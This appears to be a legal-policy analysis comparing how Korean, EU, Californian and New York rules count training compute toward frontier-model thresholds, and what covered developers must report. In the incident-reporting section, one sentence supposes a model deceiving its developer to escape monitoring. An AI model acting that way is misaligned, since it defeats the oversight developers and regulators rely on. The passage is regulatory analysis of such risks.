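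In reinforcement learning, the model produces many attempts at a task, such as a mathematical proof or a piece of software, and the developer uses scores for those attempts to adjust the model's parameters. The draft rule covers both steps because the attempts are produced for training, even though producing them resembles ordinary use of the model. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, generating 10 trillion tokens of attempts takes about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, and training on them takes up to 6 × 10^24 more. Low-scoring attempts can still contribute to training by showing the model what to avoid. Some methods, however, compare several attempts at the same task and make no adjustment if all of them receive the same score. The compute used for those attempts could qualify for exclusion, but only a developer with detailed records could separate it out.

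Distillation leaves the largest amount of compute in doubt. Suppose a company trains a small model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP on the answers of a large model that took 2 × 10^26 to train. The small model's own training counts, and so does the compute used to generate the answers, on the same reasoning as for synthetic data. If the large model's training also counted, the small model would be at about twice the threshold instead of about 5% of it. The draft's wording could be read that way, since the large model's training clearly contributed to the small one's abilities. But it would be strange if anyone who trained a modest chatbot on a leading one's output had to count the leading model's compute, often without knowing the figure. The decree's reference to the compute used for training the system supports excluding the large model's training. Excluding it, however, lets a company use distillation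 to build a capable model while staying well below the threshold.

Merging models takes very little compute. Averaging four models of 400 billion parameters, for example, takes a few trillion operations. The merged model's cumulative total therefore depends almost entirely on how the training of the original models is added up. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP, fine-tunes three copies for different subjects with 10^25 each, and merges the copies. Each copy has a cumulative total of 9 × 10^25, which is below the threshold. The sensible way to calculate the merged model's total is to count the base once and the fine-tuning of each copy once, which gives 1.1 × 10^26. Adding the three copies' totals would give 2.7 × 10^26, but that counts the base three times. Either figure puts the merged model above the threshold, even though each copy is below it.

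A cumulative total also includes fine-tuning after release. A model released at 9.2 × 10^25 FLOP passes the threshold after three updates of 3 × 10^24 each. MSIT's draft and its critics both count fine-tuning and the original training in the same total, so fine-tuning by a different company could also push a model past the threshold. BSA's objections to the resulting split of responsibility concern "substantial modification", another term in Article 3 of the draft.

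The word "system" is also ambiguous. BSA points out that developers can build one language model into hundreds of systems, such as translation apps and chatbots, and asks MSIT to confirm that the Article 32 duties apply to models. Whether the threshold applies to models or systems can also change the result. For example, a chatbot might pass easy questions to one model and hard ones to another, each trained separately with 6 × 10^25 FLOP. Neither model is above the threshold, but the system's combined training compute is 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is. The Act regulates systems, so it could be read as requiring the two figures to be added. But the result would then depend on how a company packages its products, and a company could stay under the threshold by offering the two models under separate names.

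### What counts as a "substantial contribution"

The English phrase suggests that small contributions don't count. BSA's Korean text uses *siljiljeogeuro* (실질적으로), which can mean "substantially" but also "in substance" or "really". On that second meaning, the developer must count any real contribution, however small, and may leave out only computation that made no real contribution to the model, such as steps lost in a crash.

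The difference matters because extra compute brings diminishing returns. Assume, for illustration, that a model's prediction error falls in proportion to C^(−0.05), where C is its training compute. The last tenth of a run then reduces the error by only about 0.5%. If "substantial" meant "large", a developer could argue that the last tenth of a run of 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP contributed nothing substantial, and report 9.45 × 10^25, below the threshold. It could make a similar argument about any other tenth, or divide the run into a thousand stages and call each one insignificant. A regulator would reject these arguments, but this reading would give it a poor basis for doing so. Under the other reading, the argument fails because the last tenth did improve the model.

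In the Korean version, BSA paraphrases the draft's provision on substantial modification with *sangdanghage* (상당하게), "considerably", although the heading of the same paragraph uses *siljiljeok*. If MSIT's draft itself uses different words for modifications and contributions, the drafters may have meant the exclusion to depend on whether a contribution was real. BSA's wording alone cannot establish that.

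Which computation counts also depends on what it has to improve. The Korean text uses *seongneung* (성능), which usually means "performance", while BSA's English text has "capabilities". Fine-tuning a model to refuse requests for help with weapons, for example, can slightly lower its scores on other tests. On a literal reading, such training does not contribute to performance and could be left out. It usually takes little computation, but it would be odd for a safety law to exclude safety training. MSIT could avoid this by stating that all fine-tuning of the final model counts.

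Neither version of BSA's quotation identifies who decides what to exclude. Korean often omits the subject, so *jeoehal su itda* (제외할 수 있다), "may exclude", could refer to either the company or the ministry. In practice the company has to decide first, as it does on coverage in general. If its exclusions bring the total below 10^26 FLOP, the ministry might never see the calculation.

A developer cannot know before a run which parts will crash, fail or prove useless, so it can apply the exclusion with confidence only afterwards. A cautious developer would therefore plan around the total computation and subtract any excluded portion later, even if that means preparing for duties that turn out not to apply.

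The evidence is easiest to obtain for stages that follow one another. A developer can test the model before and after a round of fine-tuning and compare the scores. To measure the effect of a data filter or an early experiment, the developer would have to train the model again without that step, which for a large model could cost as much as the original run. A stage might also improve a model's programming and worsen its French, and the quoted rule does not specify which test result to use.

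### BSA's objection

BSA asks MSIT to define "substantial contribution". It argues that fine-tuning, continued training and adapting a model to an application are routine, and that businesses need to know which of these could bring them under Article 32. MSIT is not known to have replied on this point.

BSA's request is reasonable, but its concern about routine work is largely misplaced. Fine-tuning a model of 400 billion parameters on 1 billion tokens takes about 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.0024% of the threshold. A company would need more than 4 trillion tokens to add 10^25 FLOP. Fine-tuning by ordinary customers will therefore not push a model over the threshold unless the base model is already very close to it. The definition matters most to the few companies that train the largest models, because the compute they use on lost training steps, discarded text and experiments can amount to 10^25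 FLOP or more. BSA also writes that any AI trained above 10^26 FLOP is in scope, which is wrong according to its own summary of the decree's three conditions.

BSA doesn't offer its own definition, although it proposes specific harms for the draft's definition of a safety incident. One solution would be to drop the exclusion. That would remove the argument about contributions, but two developers could then produce equally capable models with different compute totals because one suffered more crashes. The developer with more crashes would face the safety duties while its competitor did not, even though its model was no more dangerous.

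MSIT could instead have developers count an operation only if its result became part of the final model or of the data used to train it. Pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data would count, while abandoned runs and small experiments would not. A developer could show this from its training records without measuring how much each stage helped. This test would leave out some useful compute, above all the experiments, and would still need a separate sentence on distillation to say whether the larger model's own training counts. But a developer and an official looking at the same records would reach the same answer much more often than with the draft's test.

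### Methods, precision and margins of error

Two people who agree on what to count may still get different totals if they use different methods. The safety guideline in the September 2025 package described three approaches, which Baker Botts lists as theoretical estimation, empirical or statistical methods, and hardware logs. Theoretical estimation presumably means a formula such as 6 × parameters × tokens, while hardware logs would provide the data for an estimate based on chips and running time. An empirical method might measure a short stretch of training and project the result to the whole run. Because the guideline is not binding and offers several approaches, it does not require a company to use any particular one.

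The choice of method can change whether a run meets the threshold. With full recomputation, the run described above has 8 × 10^25 FLOP by the formula and almost 1.07 × 10^26 by the hardware log. A company that used the formula would leave recomputation and lost steps out of the total without having to justify excluding them, while a company that used logs would have to justify the exclusion. MSIT should therefore settle the method together with the list of components, or at least require companies to explain differences between the formula and the logs when a total is close to the threshold.

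BSA's quotations and the summaries by Baker Botts and Bae, Kim & Lee do not mention a required number format for the calculations. Chips can store numbers in 32, 16, 8 or fewer bits. A rule that counts floating-point operations counts each one equally whatever its number format, so a developer that switches from 16 to 8 bits does not lower its total, although it may finish sooner. Integer operations are not floating-point operations, so on a literal reading a developer that trains partly with integers could leave those operations out, even though they do the same job.

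The same sources give no rule on rounding or margin of error either. The decree's wording, 10^26 or more, implies an exact boundary, so 9.96 × 10^25 is below it, even though it rounds to 1.0 × 10^26 at two digits. Few estimates are that precise. If a developer calculates 9.5 × 10^25 with a 10% margin of error, the true total could be between about 8.6 × 10^25 and 1.05 × 10^26. The developer could report its best estimate and consider itself below the threshold, or prepare to comply because the total might be above it. MSIT would have difficulty challenging the first choice without the company's logs, because outsiders have to guess the number of chips and their utilisation, which usually makes their margin of error much wider than 10%.

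## One training run counted under Korean, EU and US rules

Suppose a company trains a general-purpose language model. It uses 7 × 10^25 FLOP for pretraining, 2 × 10^25 for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and 1.5 × 10^25 to generate synthetic data. It had already used 1 × 10^25 on an earlier pretraining run that it abandoned. To keep the first count simple, assume the company started the final run from scratch, kept the synthetic data private, used only floating-point arithmetic and needed no recomputation.

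Without the synthetic data and the abandoned run, the total is 9 × 10^25 FLOP. Adding only the abandoned run gives exactly 10^26, adding only the synthetic data gives 1.05 × 10^26, and adding both gives 1.15 × 10^26. Even the lowest total is nine times the EU's threshold of 10^25. Korea, California and New York use 10^26, so the result there depends on which items are counted.

### What the EU counts

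The AI Act strongly suggests that computation used to generate synthetic data counts towards its threshold. The threshold in *Article 51*, the European Commission's online copy of the provision, applies to the cumulative computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations. Under Recital 111, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, this includes activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Courts use recitals, which are part of a law's preamble, to interpret its articles, but recitals create no duties of their own. The figure in artificialintelligenceact.eu's copy of Article 51 was still 10^25 in September 2026.

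The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) are more detailed. They do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. As a general rule, developers should count "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". The company's pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning therefore count, as does the compute it used to generate synthetic data, because the data is not public. This includes the compute for samples it discarded, because it needed all of them to find the best ones. The Korean draft is unclear on this point.

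Two rules in the guidelines cover most abandoned runs, although the guidelines do not mention such runs by name. A developer that builds a model from existing parameters counts the compute used to train them. It need not count compute that helped the model only through what people learned, such as exploratory research or failed experiments with synthetic data. The company in the example kept nothing from its failed run except experience, so it can leave the run out and report 1.05 × 10^26. If it had started the final run from the last saved copy of the failed one, its total would be 1.15 × 10^26.

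Recital 111 is better read as excluding the failed run if nothing from it is reused, because the recital refers to improving "the model", and nothing from the failed run is in the model that the company releases. Under the Commission's guidelines and the Korean draft, too, the test is contribution rather than intention. The recital might still support the higher figure, because the word "intended" suggests that purpose matters more than success, and the company intended the failed run to produce a capable model.

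The European Commission also settles several cases that the Korean draft leaves open. Developers may leave out:

- evaluations and other purely diagnostic work
- the training of a larger model from which they distil a smaller one
- the training of auxiliary models, such as a reward model that scores answers during reinforcement learning
- the recomputation of intermediate results to save memory

The compute count for a merged model includes the training of the models whose parameters it combines. The Commission notes that the list of exclusions may change as technology evolves.

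The EU exemption for public synthetic data is harder to defend. The Commission explains that such data may be indistinguishable from other public data, which makes sense for a developer that downloads text from the internet. But the wording also seems to cover a developer that generates the data itself and then publishes it, even though that developer can know exactly how much compute it used. The company in the example would gain nothing by publishing, since its total would still be 9 × 10^25, far above the EU threshold. For a run a tenth of the size, however, publishing the data would reduce the total from 1.05 × 10^25 to 9 × 10^24, just below the threshold.

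For models without systemic risk, the guidelines count only compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters. A developer with one very large and one small model may therefore have to count their compute differently. The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or can generate images or video from text. The example model exceeds that figure however its compute is counted.

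### What California and New York count

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive's copy of the enacted law, has a much shorter counting rule. The threshold is 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", and the count must include the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. SB 53 does not mention synthetic data, data cleaning, abandoned runs or distillation.

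The company's total in California is therefore at least 9 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold. The company could argue that the compute used to generate synthetic data does not count, because the legislature listed only forms of training. If legislators had wanted a broader rule, they could have borrowed from recital 111, which the EU had adopted the year before.

But "include" usually introduces a minimum, not a complete list. The law also refers to computing "for" the original training run, which arguably covers generating text for the model to learn from. On this reading the total is 1.05 × 10^26, and the company has a frontier model. This reading also fits the law's purpose better, because otherwise a developer could shift compute from training to data generation and stay below the threshold with an equally capable model. The attempts that a model generates during reinforcement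 learning already count as part of a listed stage, and it would be odd to exclude very similar operations because the developer ran them before training. Still, a court could accept the narrower reading, so a company near the threshold cannot be sure whether its model qualifies.

The abandoned run is harder to include in the compute total under SB 53, because the law refers to the original training run in the singular and the company did not use the abandoned run to train the model it later released.

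New York's RAISE Act now has the same counting rule. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced the 2025 version with one closely modelled on California's. The governor signed it on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026), and the rules take effect on 1 January 2027.

Under the earlier version of New York's law, the result would have depended on the price of compute. That version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of over $100 million, as well as any model distilled from a frontier model, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The original definitions, published by the New York State Senate, required developers to calculate the cost from average US cloud prices at the start of training. The Commission's worked examples assume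 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s and 50% utilisation for a common Nvidia chip, the H100. At that rate, 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP takes about 59 million chip-hours. The law would therefore have covered the model at an average price of $2 an hour, or $118 million in total, but not at $1.50, or about $88 million.

The old distillation rule could have covered a small model with hardly any training compute of its own. The EU, by contrast, does not count the training of the larger model from which the small model was distilled, and the two state laws no longer address whether that training counts.

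The phrase "integer or floating-point operations" already appeared in President Biden's revoked executive order. The order set a general threshold of 10^26 and a lower one of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. It did not list the stages that count toward the threshold, so a company could have defended any of the totals in the example. California kept the order's main figure and unit, and added the rule on fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

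### The results side by side

| Text | Synthetic data (1.5 × 10^25) | Abandoned run (1 × 10^25) | Total it supports | Does the run reach the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korea: decree | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | At least 9 × 10^25; higher totals arguable | Open |
| Korea: draft notice | Probably counts | Probably excludable | 1.05 × 10^26 | Probably |
| EU: Article 51 and recital 111 | Counts | Not mentioned | 1.05 × 10^26; 1.15 × 10^26 arguable | Yes |
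| EU: guidelines | Counts unless public | Counts if the developer reuses its parameters | 1.05 × 10^26 | Yes |
| California: SB 53 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | At least 9 × 10^25; 1.05 × 10^26 arguable | Open |
| New York: RAISE Act as amended | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | At least 9 × 10^25; 1.05 × 10^26 arguable | Open |
| US: executive order of 2023 (revoked) | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Any of the totals | Open |

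The total would be exactly 10^26 if the company published its synthetic data and started the final run from the abandoned one. That would meet the Korean threshold of 10^26 or more, but not the American threshold of more than 10^26. This difference would matter mainly if regulators let companies round their totals.

### Integer operations

The Korean and EU thresholds refer only to floating-point operations, while the two US state laws also count integer operations. MSIT cited the American standard for its figure but left out integer operations.

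The difference is most likely to matter for synthetic data. Developers often convert a finished model to 8-bit integers to run it more cheaply, and the company might use such a model to generate all its synthetic data. Nearly all of those 1.5 × 10^25 operations would then be integer operations. On a literal reading of the decree, the Korean total would fall to about 9 × 10^25, even if the draft notice took effect and synthetic data counted. The California total would stay the same, because whether synthetic data counts there does not depend on the number format.

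The EU's literal total would also fall to about 9 × 10^25. The guidelines tell developers to count all operations equally "independently of floating-point precision", which stops them from discounting 8-bit floating-point numbers but doesn't clearly cover integers. If a developer trains a powerful model largely with integers and its total is below the threshold, the Commission can still designate the model. It can consider the estimated cost or duration of training as well as FLOP, according to Annex XIII at artificialintelligenceact.eu. Korea has no such power, so MSIT would need to interpret "floating-point operations" loosely, or the government would need to amend the decree.

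### Forecasts and final counts

Under the EU guidelines, developers should estimate the cumulative total before the large pretraining run begins. If the estimate exceeds 10^25, they then have two weeks to notify the Commission. If it doesn't, they should track actual and expected compute during training and for the rest of the model's life.

The company in the example plans to use 7 × 10^25 FLOP for pretraining alone, so it knows in advance that it will pass the EU threshold of 10^25. On a cluster that performs 6.4 × 10^18 operations per second, pretraining would take about 127 days and pass the threshold after 18 days. A company that waited for the actual count could therefore notify the Commission several weeks late. The EU rule works well here because the planned total is far above the threshold. A forecast of 1.05 × 10^25 would be much less certain, and the company would have to notify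 the Commission based on a figure that might prove too high.

The Commission evidently counts fine-tuning after release, since it expects developers to monitor their training-compute totals throughout a model's life. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act could suggest otherwise, because it refers to activities before deployment. The California and New York laws explicitly include any subsequent fine-tuning.

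California also uses forecasts, but to decide whether a company is a frontier developer. A company qualifies if it has started training a frontier model and has used, or "intends to use", enough compute on it to exceed the threshold. Suppose the company had planned the failed run at 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and stopped after 1 × 10^25. It would have become a frontier developer when that run began, even if its later model stays below the threshold. The practical effect may be small, because a developer's transparency report is due only when it releases a frontier model. SB 53 also never requires the company to send the state a compute figure.

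New York uses the same definition, but the forecast matters more there. Under the amended law, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. A company therefore needs to know whether its model will exceed 10^26 operations before it trains the model in New York or, if it trains elsewhere, before it offers the model there. The statement must give the company's name, addresses, main owners and contacts. It does not have to include training compute, although the state office that receives it may ask for more information.

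Of the three sets of rules, Korea's comes closest to using a final count of training compute. The decree refers to compute used for training, and under the draft notice developers could not determine what to exclude until the run was over.

### Methods and margins of error

The European Commission accepts any estimation method if, in the developer's best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30%. It describes two approaches, corresponding to the two formulas introduced at the start. Developers should document their assumptions, describe their method and report the total to two significant figures. The company would therefore report 1.05 × 10^26 as 1.1 × 10^26.

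California and New York do not prescribe a method or a margin of error. The Korean guideline of September 2025 offered three methods, none of them compulsory.

The EU's 30% margin is narrow enough to establish whether this run exceeds the EU threshold, but too wide to establish whether it exceeds the others, which are set at 10^26. An estimate of 9 × 10^25 has a range of 6.3 × 10^25 to 1.17 × 10^26, and an estimate of 1.05 × 10^26 has a range of about 7.4 × 10^25 to 1.37 × 10^26. Both ranges include 10^26. The range would exclude that figure only if the estimate were below about 7.7 × 10^25 or above about 1.43 × 10^26. An estimate that satisfies the Commission may therefore not be precise enough to determine whether the model is covered in California.

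A small error in the assumed utilisation would be enough to change the result. Suppose the company assumes 50% during pretraining, as the Commission does in its examples, but the chips average 43%. The pretraining figure then falls from 7 × 10^25 to 6 × 10^25, and the total with synthetic data falls from 1.05 × 10^26 to 9.5 × 10^25. The original estimate was about 10% too high, which is well within the error the EU allows.

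Recomputation can have an even larger effect. If the chips repeat every forward pass to save memory, pretraining takes about 9.3 × 10^25 operations instead of the 7 × 10^25 that the standard formula gives. The EU lets the company leave out the difference. A developer that starts from hardware logs has to subtract it or use a utilisation figure that counts only the operations in the formula. The state laws refer to the quantity of computing power used in training, which, read literally, includes every operation the chips performed. The company's total in California would then be about 1.13 × 10^26, even without the synthetic data or the abandoned run, rather than the 9 × 10^25 that appeared to be below the threshold.

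Outsiders cannot check such choices without the company's records. California's Department of Technology will have to consider this problem when it recommends updates to the definitions by 1 January 2027. The law requires it to favour tests that outsiders can verify and whose results developers can know before training begins.

### Reporting in several places

A company that operates in all these places can't convert a single compute total from one legal system to another. A total of 1.05 × 10^26 doesn't show how much of the compute went to generating synthetic data or whether the chips used integer arithmetic. The company should record each stage separately, with operation counts from both the formula and the hardware logs, the number format, which saved parameters it reused and whether it published the data. It can then calculate a total under any of the rules, including the Korean notice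 if MSIT adopts it in a different form.

The EU notification needs particular care because it comes first and includes a compute estimate. Before or shortly after training begins, the company in the example would tell the Commission that it expects to use 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. It might then treat the model as outside SB 53, on the ground that only 9 × 10^25 FLOP counts in California. Both positions can be correct, but if California's Attorney General disputed the second, the EU estimate would be good evidence of how much compute the company intended to use. The company would have to show that the difference came from the synthetic data and defend its view that SB 53 doesn't count that compute.

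The company may save money by treating the model as a frontier model everywhere and avoiding the dispute. The EU already requires it to assess and reduce serious risks from models with systemic risk, so it could reuse much of that work in California and New York. A developer that doesn't offer its models in the EU would save less. In Korea, the company would still have to assess the decree's other two conditions.

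New York and California may also fill the gaps in their rules at different times. New York's new office may adopt regulations to implement the RAISE Act, and these could specify whether synthetic data and recomputation count. In California, legislators removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition by regulation, according to a State Assembly committee analysis. If New York decided to count synthetic data, the example model would be a frontier model there, but its status under California's identically worded definition would remain open to dispute.

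## What covered companies must do, and who is responsible after a model is modified

Article 32 requires a company with a covered system to manage the system's risks, monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT. The ministry gave the details in guidelines released on 22 January 2026, the day the Act took effect. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and ICT released artificial intelligence safety assurance guidelines*, an entry in a database of technology regulation, describes them as a reference instrument that the ministry may revise.

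### Assessing risks and submitting the results

The guidelines expect a company to look for errors, bias, security weaknesses, possible misuse and systemic risks, according to Eichen's guide to the Act for ZwillGen. The company should draw on research, past incidents and red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make the system do harm. If such a test showed that a model gives useful advice on sabotaging a water treatment plant, a group with varied expertise, independent of the development, business and marketing teams, would judge how severe and how likely the harm is and how well the company could control it. The company would choose a remedy, such as training the model to refuse, and get approval at a higher level for greater risks. It would then repeat the assessment to check that the remedy worked. The guidelines also expect the company to update its assessments every quarter.

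The company should define in advance what counts as an incident, watch for early warning signs and appoint a response team that can call on outside experts. It should also write procedures for each stage of the response and train everyone involved with the system to follow them.

A company has three months to submit the results, counted from when it determines that its system is covered, not from the release date, so MSIT may receive the documents after the public has started using the system. Eichen adds that the company must submit again within one month if it discovers new risks or a modification increases the risk. Article 32 doesn't require the minister's approval before release.

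### Reporting safety incidents

Under the guidelines, a company reports a safety incident to MSIT in three stages, and the draft notice of 2026 would make these stages binding. Article 8(3) of the draft requires a first report within 24 hours of the company learning of the incident, a report on its initial response within 7 days and a final report within 15 days. The 7-day and 15-day periods both run from the date of the first report, as the Korean version of BSA's comments makes clear. A company that learns of an incident on 1 March and reports it on 2 March therefore has until 9 March for the second report and until 17 March for the final one. By the final deadline, it must explain the cause, the scale of the harm and the follow-up measures, including how it removed any remaining risk, and present a plan to prevent a recurrence.

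Article 2 of the draft defines "risk" as a combination of how likely an AI is to violate a person's life, body or fundamental rights and how severe the damage could be. An "AI-related safety incident" is a case in which such a risk "is actually realized, or a serious harm to public safety arises", because of a malfunction or a similar cause. BSA objects that these definitions are too vague. It is unclear, for example, whether an infringement of the "body" requires physical injury. The fundamental rights in the Korean constitution include equality, privacy, property, choice of occupation and protection of a person's honour.

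BSA says an incident clearly has to be severe before a company must report it, but then warns that companies might have to report minor errors. The warning fits the text better, because the word "serious" applies only to harm to public safety. If a chatbot falsely states that a named teacher has a criminal record, the statement harms the teacher's honour, and on a literal reading the developer has 24 hours to tell the ministry. According to Eichen's summary, the guidelines avoid this result by defining an incident as an event with a significant impact on life, safety, fundamental rights or public safety.

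According to Bae, Kim & Lee, the September 2025 draft defined risk as the possibility that an AI system would infringe fundamental rights or endanger public safety, but only in technically foreseeable cases. The 2026 definition, as BSA quotes it, is not limited to foreseeable cases.

BSA wants MSIT to replace the general wording with specific harms such as death, serious physical injury and major property damage. That would make the rule easier to apply, but it might exclude a leak of millions of medical records, which would violate fundamental rights without injuring anyone. MSIT could solve most of the problem by requiring a serious effect in every case, as its guidelines already do.

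The draft may also miss some of the incidents that the Assembly wrote Article 32 to cover. A terrorist might get useful help from a model that works as its developer designed it, and it is doubtful that this counts as "a malfunction or a similar cause". The draft requires no report of a near miss, such as when a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring but the developer stops it in time, because nothing has been "realized". California's SB 53 covers some deception of this kind, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

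BSA considers the deadlines too short. It points out that the EU's AI Act generally allows 15 days for reporting serious incidents involving high-risk systems, 10 days if someone may have died, and 2 days for widespread infringements or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. However, the EU's high-risk systems resemble Korea's high-impact category. A closer comparison is the AI Act's separate requirement that developers of models with systemic risk report serious incidents "without undue delay". In addition, the first report in Korea only has to announce the incident, and the explanation comes later.

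The objection to the 15-day deadline for the final report is stronger, because a company may need months to find out why a large model behaved as it did. It also cannot remove a remaining risk that it does not yet understand. BSA proposes replacing the fixed deadline with "as soon as practicable". MSIT could instead keep the deadline, let the company report what it knows by then, and require it to supplement the report later.

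The 24 hours begin when a company becomes aware of an incident, and BSA asks whether this means when it first suspects one, reasonably believes that one has occurred, or confirms it. BSA prefers confirmation, but that would let a company delay its report by investigating slowly, so reasonable belief seems the better starting point. BSA also argues that a developer should not be responsible for an incident in a customer's product that it could not have known about. The awareness rule already largely protects the developer, because the 24 hours do not begin until it knows. The customer does know but may have no duty to tell anyone, which is the harder problem for MSIT.

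BSA also asks MSIT to accept incident procedures based on existing standards, such as the cybersecurity framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. MSIT would give up little by agreeing, at least for security breaches, which companies already handle under those standards.

### When a breach can lead to a fine

A company cannot be fined simply for breaching Article 32. Bae, Kim & Lee and Chambers and Partners both list three grounds for a fine under Article 43(1) of the Act: failing to give users the advance notice required by the transparency rules, failing to appoint a required domestic representative, and failing to comply with a corrective order. Cooley adds a fourth ground, refusing a government inspection, which the other two do not list.

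MSIT can therefore fine a company for breaching Article 32 only if the company ignores an order to correct the breach. Before issuing that order, MSIT has to learn of a possible breach and investigate it under Article 40. The fine can be up to 30 million won, or about $20,300. The same process applies whether the company never assessed its risks, has no incident response system or failed to submit its results. *The Basic AI Act*, VentureSquare's guide for start-ups, describes the same link between orders under Article 40 and fines under Article 43.

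It would also apply to late incident reports if the notice takes effect. A company that reported an incident three weeks late but promptly did what MSIT then ordered would pay nothing. An order can make a company submit a missing report or set up a missing team, but it cannot undo a delay during which other people were harmed.

The Korea Herald describes this as a policy of encouraging compliance over punishment, and reports that the law imposes no criminal penalties. The Ministry of Science and ICT (2026) list of the Act's articles does include one on penalties, Article 42, separate from the one on fines, but the law firms mention only administrative fines for AI companies.

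The maximum fine, 30 million won, is tiny for a company that can train a covered system. At $2 per chip-hour, a cluster of 16,000 chips costs $32,000 an hour, so the fine equals the cost of about 38 minutes of training. According to Cooley, MSIT can also order a company to suspend a service that threatens safety. A suspension could cost the company far more than the fine, but the Act's stated sanction for defying the order is the same fine. The fine therefore gives large companies little reason to obey, though they may still do so to keep the goodwill of Korean customers and officials.

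For now, even this process is largely on hold. In its 2025 comments on the draft decree, CCIA, an American trade association for computer and communications companies, asked MSIT to delay enforcement by at least six months and preferably a year. The grace period that MSIT granted runs until at least January 2027, and the ministry may extend it. The Korea Herald reports that there will be no investigations during this period, but Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content* confirms the exception for extreme cases. Eichen adds that MSIT can still issue corrective orders. Because the duties themselves have applied since January 2026, a company that puts off its risk assessment could receive an order soon after the grace period ends, and a fine if it ignores that order.

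### Domestic representatives

A foreign company without an address in Korea must appoint a domestic representative if it meets any one of three criteria, which Cooley lists as follows:

- total revenue of more than 1 trillion won in the previous year, or about $681 million
- revenue from AI services of more than 10 billion won in the previous year, or about $6.8 million at the same exchange rate
- an average of more than one million daily users in Korea during the last three months of the previous year

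The domestic representative answers MSIT's inquiries and handles safety reports. After the grace period, MSIT could fine a foreign developer directly for failing to appoint one. If the developer appointed a representative but didn't submit its safety results, MSIT would have to issue an order before it could impose a fine.

Most foreign companies that can afford to train a covered system will meet the criterion for total revenue or for AI revenue. A research group that gives its model away might meet none of the criteria, because Korean companies could run the model on their own computers without becoming the group's customers or users. Article 32 would still apply to the group if its system met the decree's conditions, but MSIT would have to deal with the group abroad.

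### When another company modifies the model

Under the guidelines, the Article 32 duties fall on the developer that trained the AI, not on companies that only use it in their products. But under Article 3(1)2 of the draft notice, an AI business operator takes on all of these duties if it substantially modifies an AI and thereby turns it into a covered system.

Suppose one company trains a base model with 9.8 × 10^25 FLOP and sells access to its parameters. Another company fine-tunes the model for programming, using 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Assume that all of this computation counts and that the result meets the technology and risk conditions. The total is

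9.8 × 10^25 + 0.3 × 10^25 = 1.01 × 10^26 FLOP

The modified model passes the threshold, although the second company contributed only about 3% of the total compute. If the modification is "substantial", the second company must assess risks across the model's whole life cycle, including the first company's training. The first company has no Article 32 duties because its own model remains below 10^26. If it had done the same fine-tuning itself, it would have been responsible for the modified model and would have had all the records.

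BSA objects that the company with the least information would bear the full burden. Fine-tuning a model does not give a company access to the original training data, the test results or the limitations known to the developer. The company may not even know that it has passed the threshold. If it can only estimate the base model's compute to within 30%, the true total could be well above or below 10^26.

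This would rarely happen to a small business. The fine-tuning takes about 1.7 million chip-hours under the European Commission's assumptions about chip speed and utilisation, or about $3.4 million at $2 an hour. A company that spends this much can also afford to test the result. It can ask for the base model's training compute before it signs a contract, but it cannot inspect training data that the seller refuses to show.

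The draft does not define "substantial modification", so it is uncertain whether the programming company's work qualifies. Counting any change that takes a model past a legal threshold as substantial would make the word redundant, because the draft separately requires that the modification turn the AI into a covered system. If "substantial" is an independent requirement, the company could argue that a 3% addition is too small. If that argument succeeded, the company would have no duties under Article 3(1)2, and the original developer would have none either, even though the model meets all three conditions of the decree.

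The guidelines offer some examples of substantial modification, which Eichen summarises. They include:

- "retaining" at least a third of the parameters
- fine-tuning that changes the system's scope or risks
- changes to the model's architecture
- integration with high-impact AI
- a new setting that expands the system's use

"Retaining" is probably a mistake for "retraining", because a company that keeps a third of a model has not modified that third. If so, the method of fine-tuning matters more than its cost. The programming company exceeds the one-third threshold if it adjusts every parameter. But it may stay far below the threshold if it freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of additional ones, as developers often do to save memory, even if the model's behaviour changes just as much.

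A modification can also make a system covered without any further training. Suppose a developer trains a weather model with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP and can show that it doesn't meet the risk condition. Another company then connects it to software that automatically switches parts of the power grid on and off. The combined system may pose a broad and serious risk, and integration with high-impact AI is one of the guidelines' examples of such a risk. The company that connected them is a better candidate for the full duties than the programming company, because it created the danger and knows how its software uses the forecasts.

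The draft notice seems to make fewer modifiers responsible than the guidelines do. As BSA describes the notice, Article 3(1)2 applies to an operator that brings an AI within the scope of Article 32. An operator that modifies a base model already covered at 2 × 10^26 FLOP would therefore fall outside that provision, however dangerous the result. Eichen's summary of the guidelines does not limit the modifier's responsibility in this way. MSIT should say whether the modifier, the original developer or both must assess the new risks in such cases.

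### Why Korea cannot simply copy the EU's one-third criterion

The European Commission also uses one third as a criterion for modifiers, but measures compute instead of parameters. Under its guidelines for general-purpose models, a company that modifies a model normally becomes the provider of the new version only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For a base model trained with 9.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The programming company used less than a tenth of this amount, so it would not become a provider in the EU.

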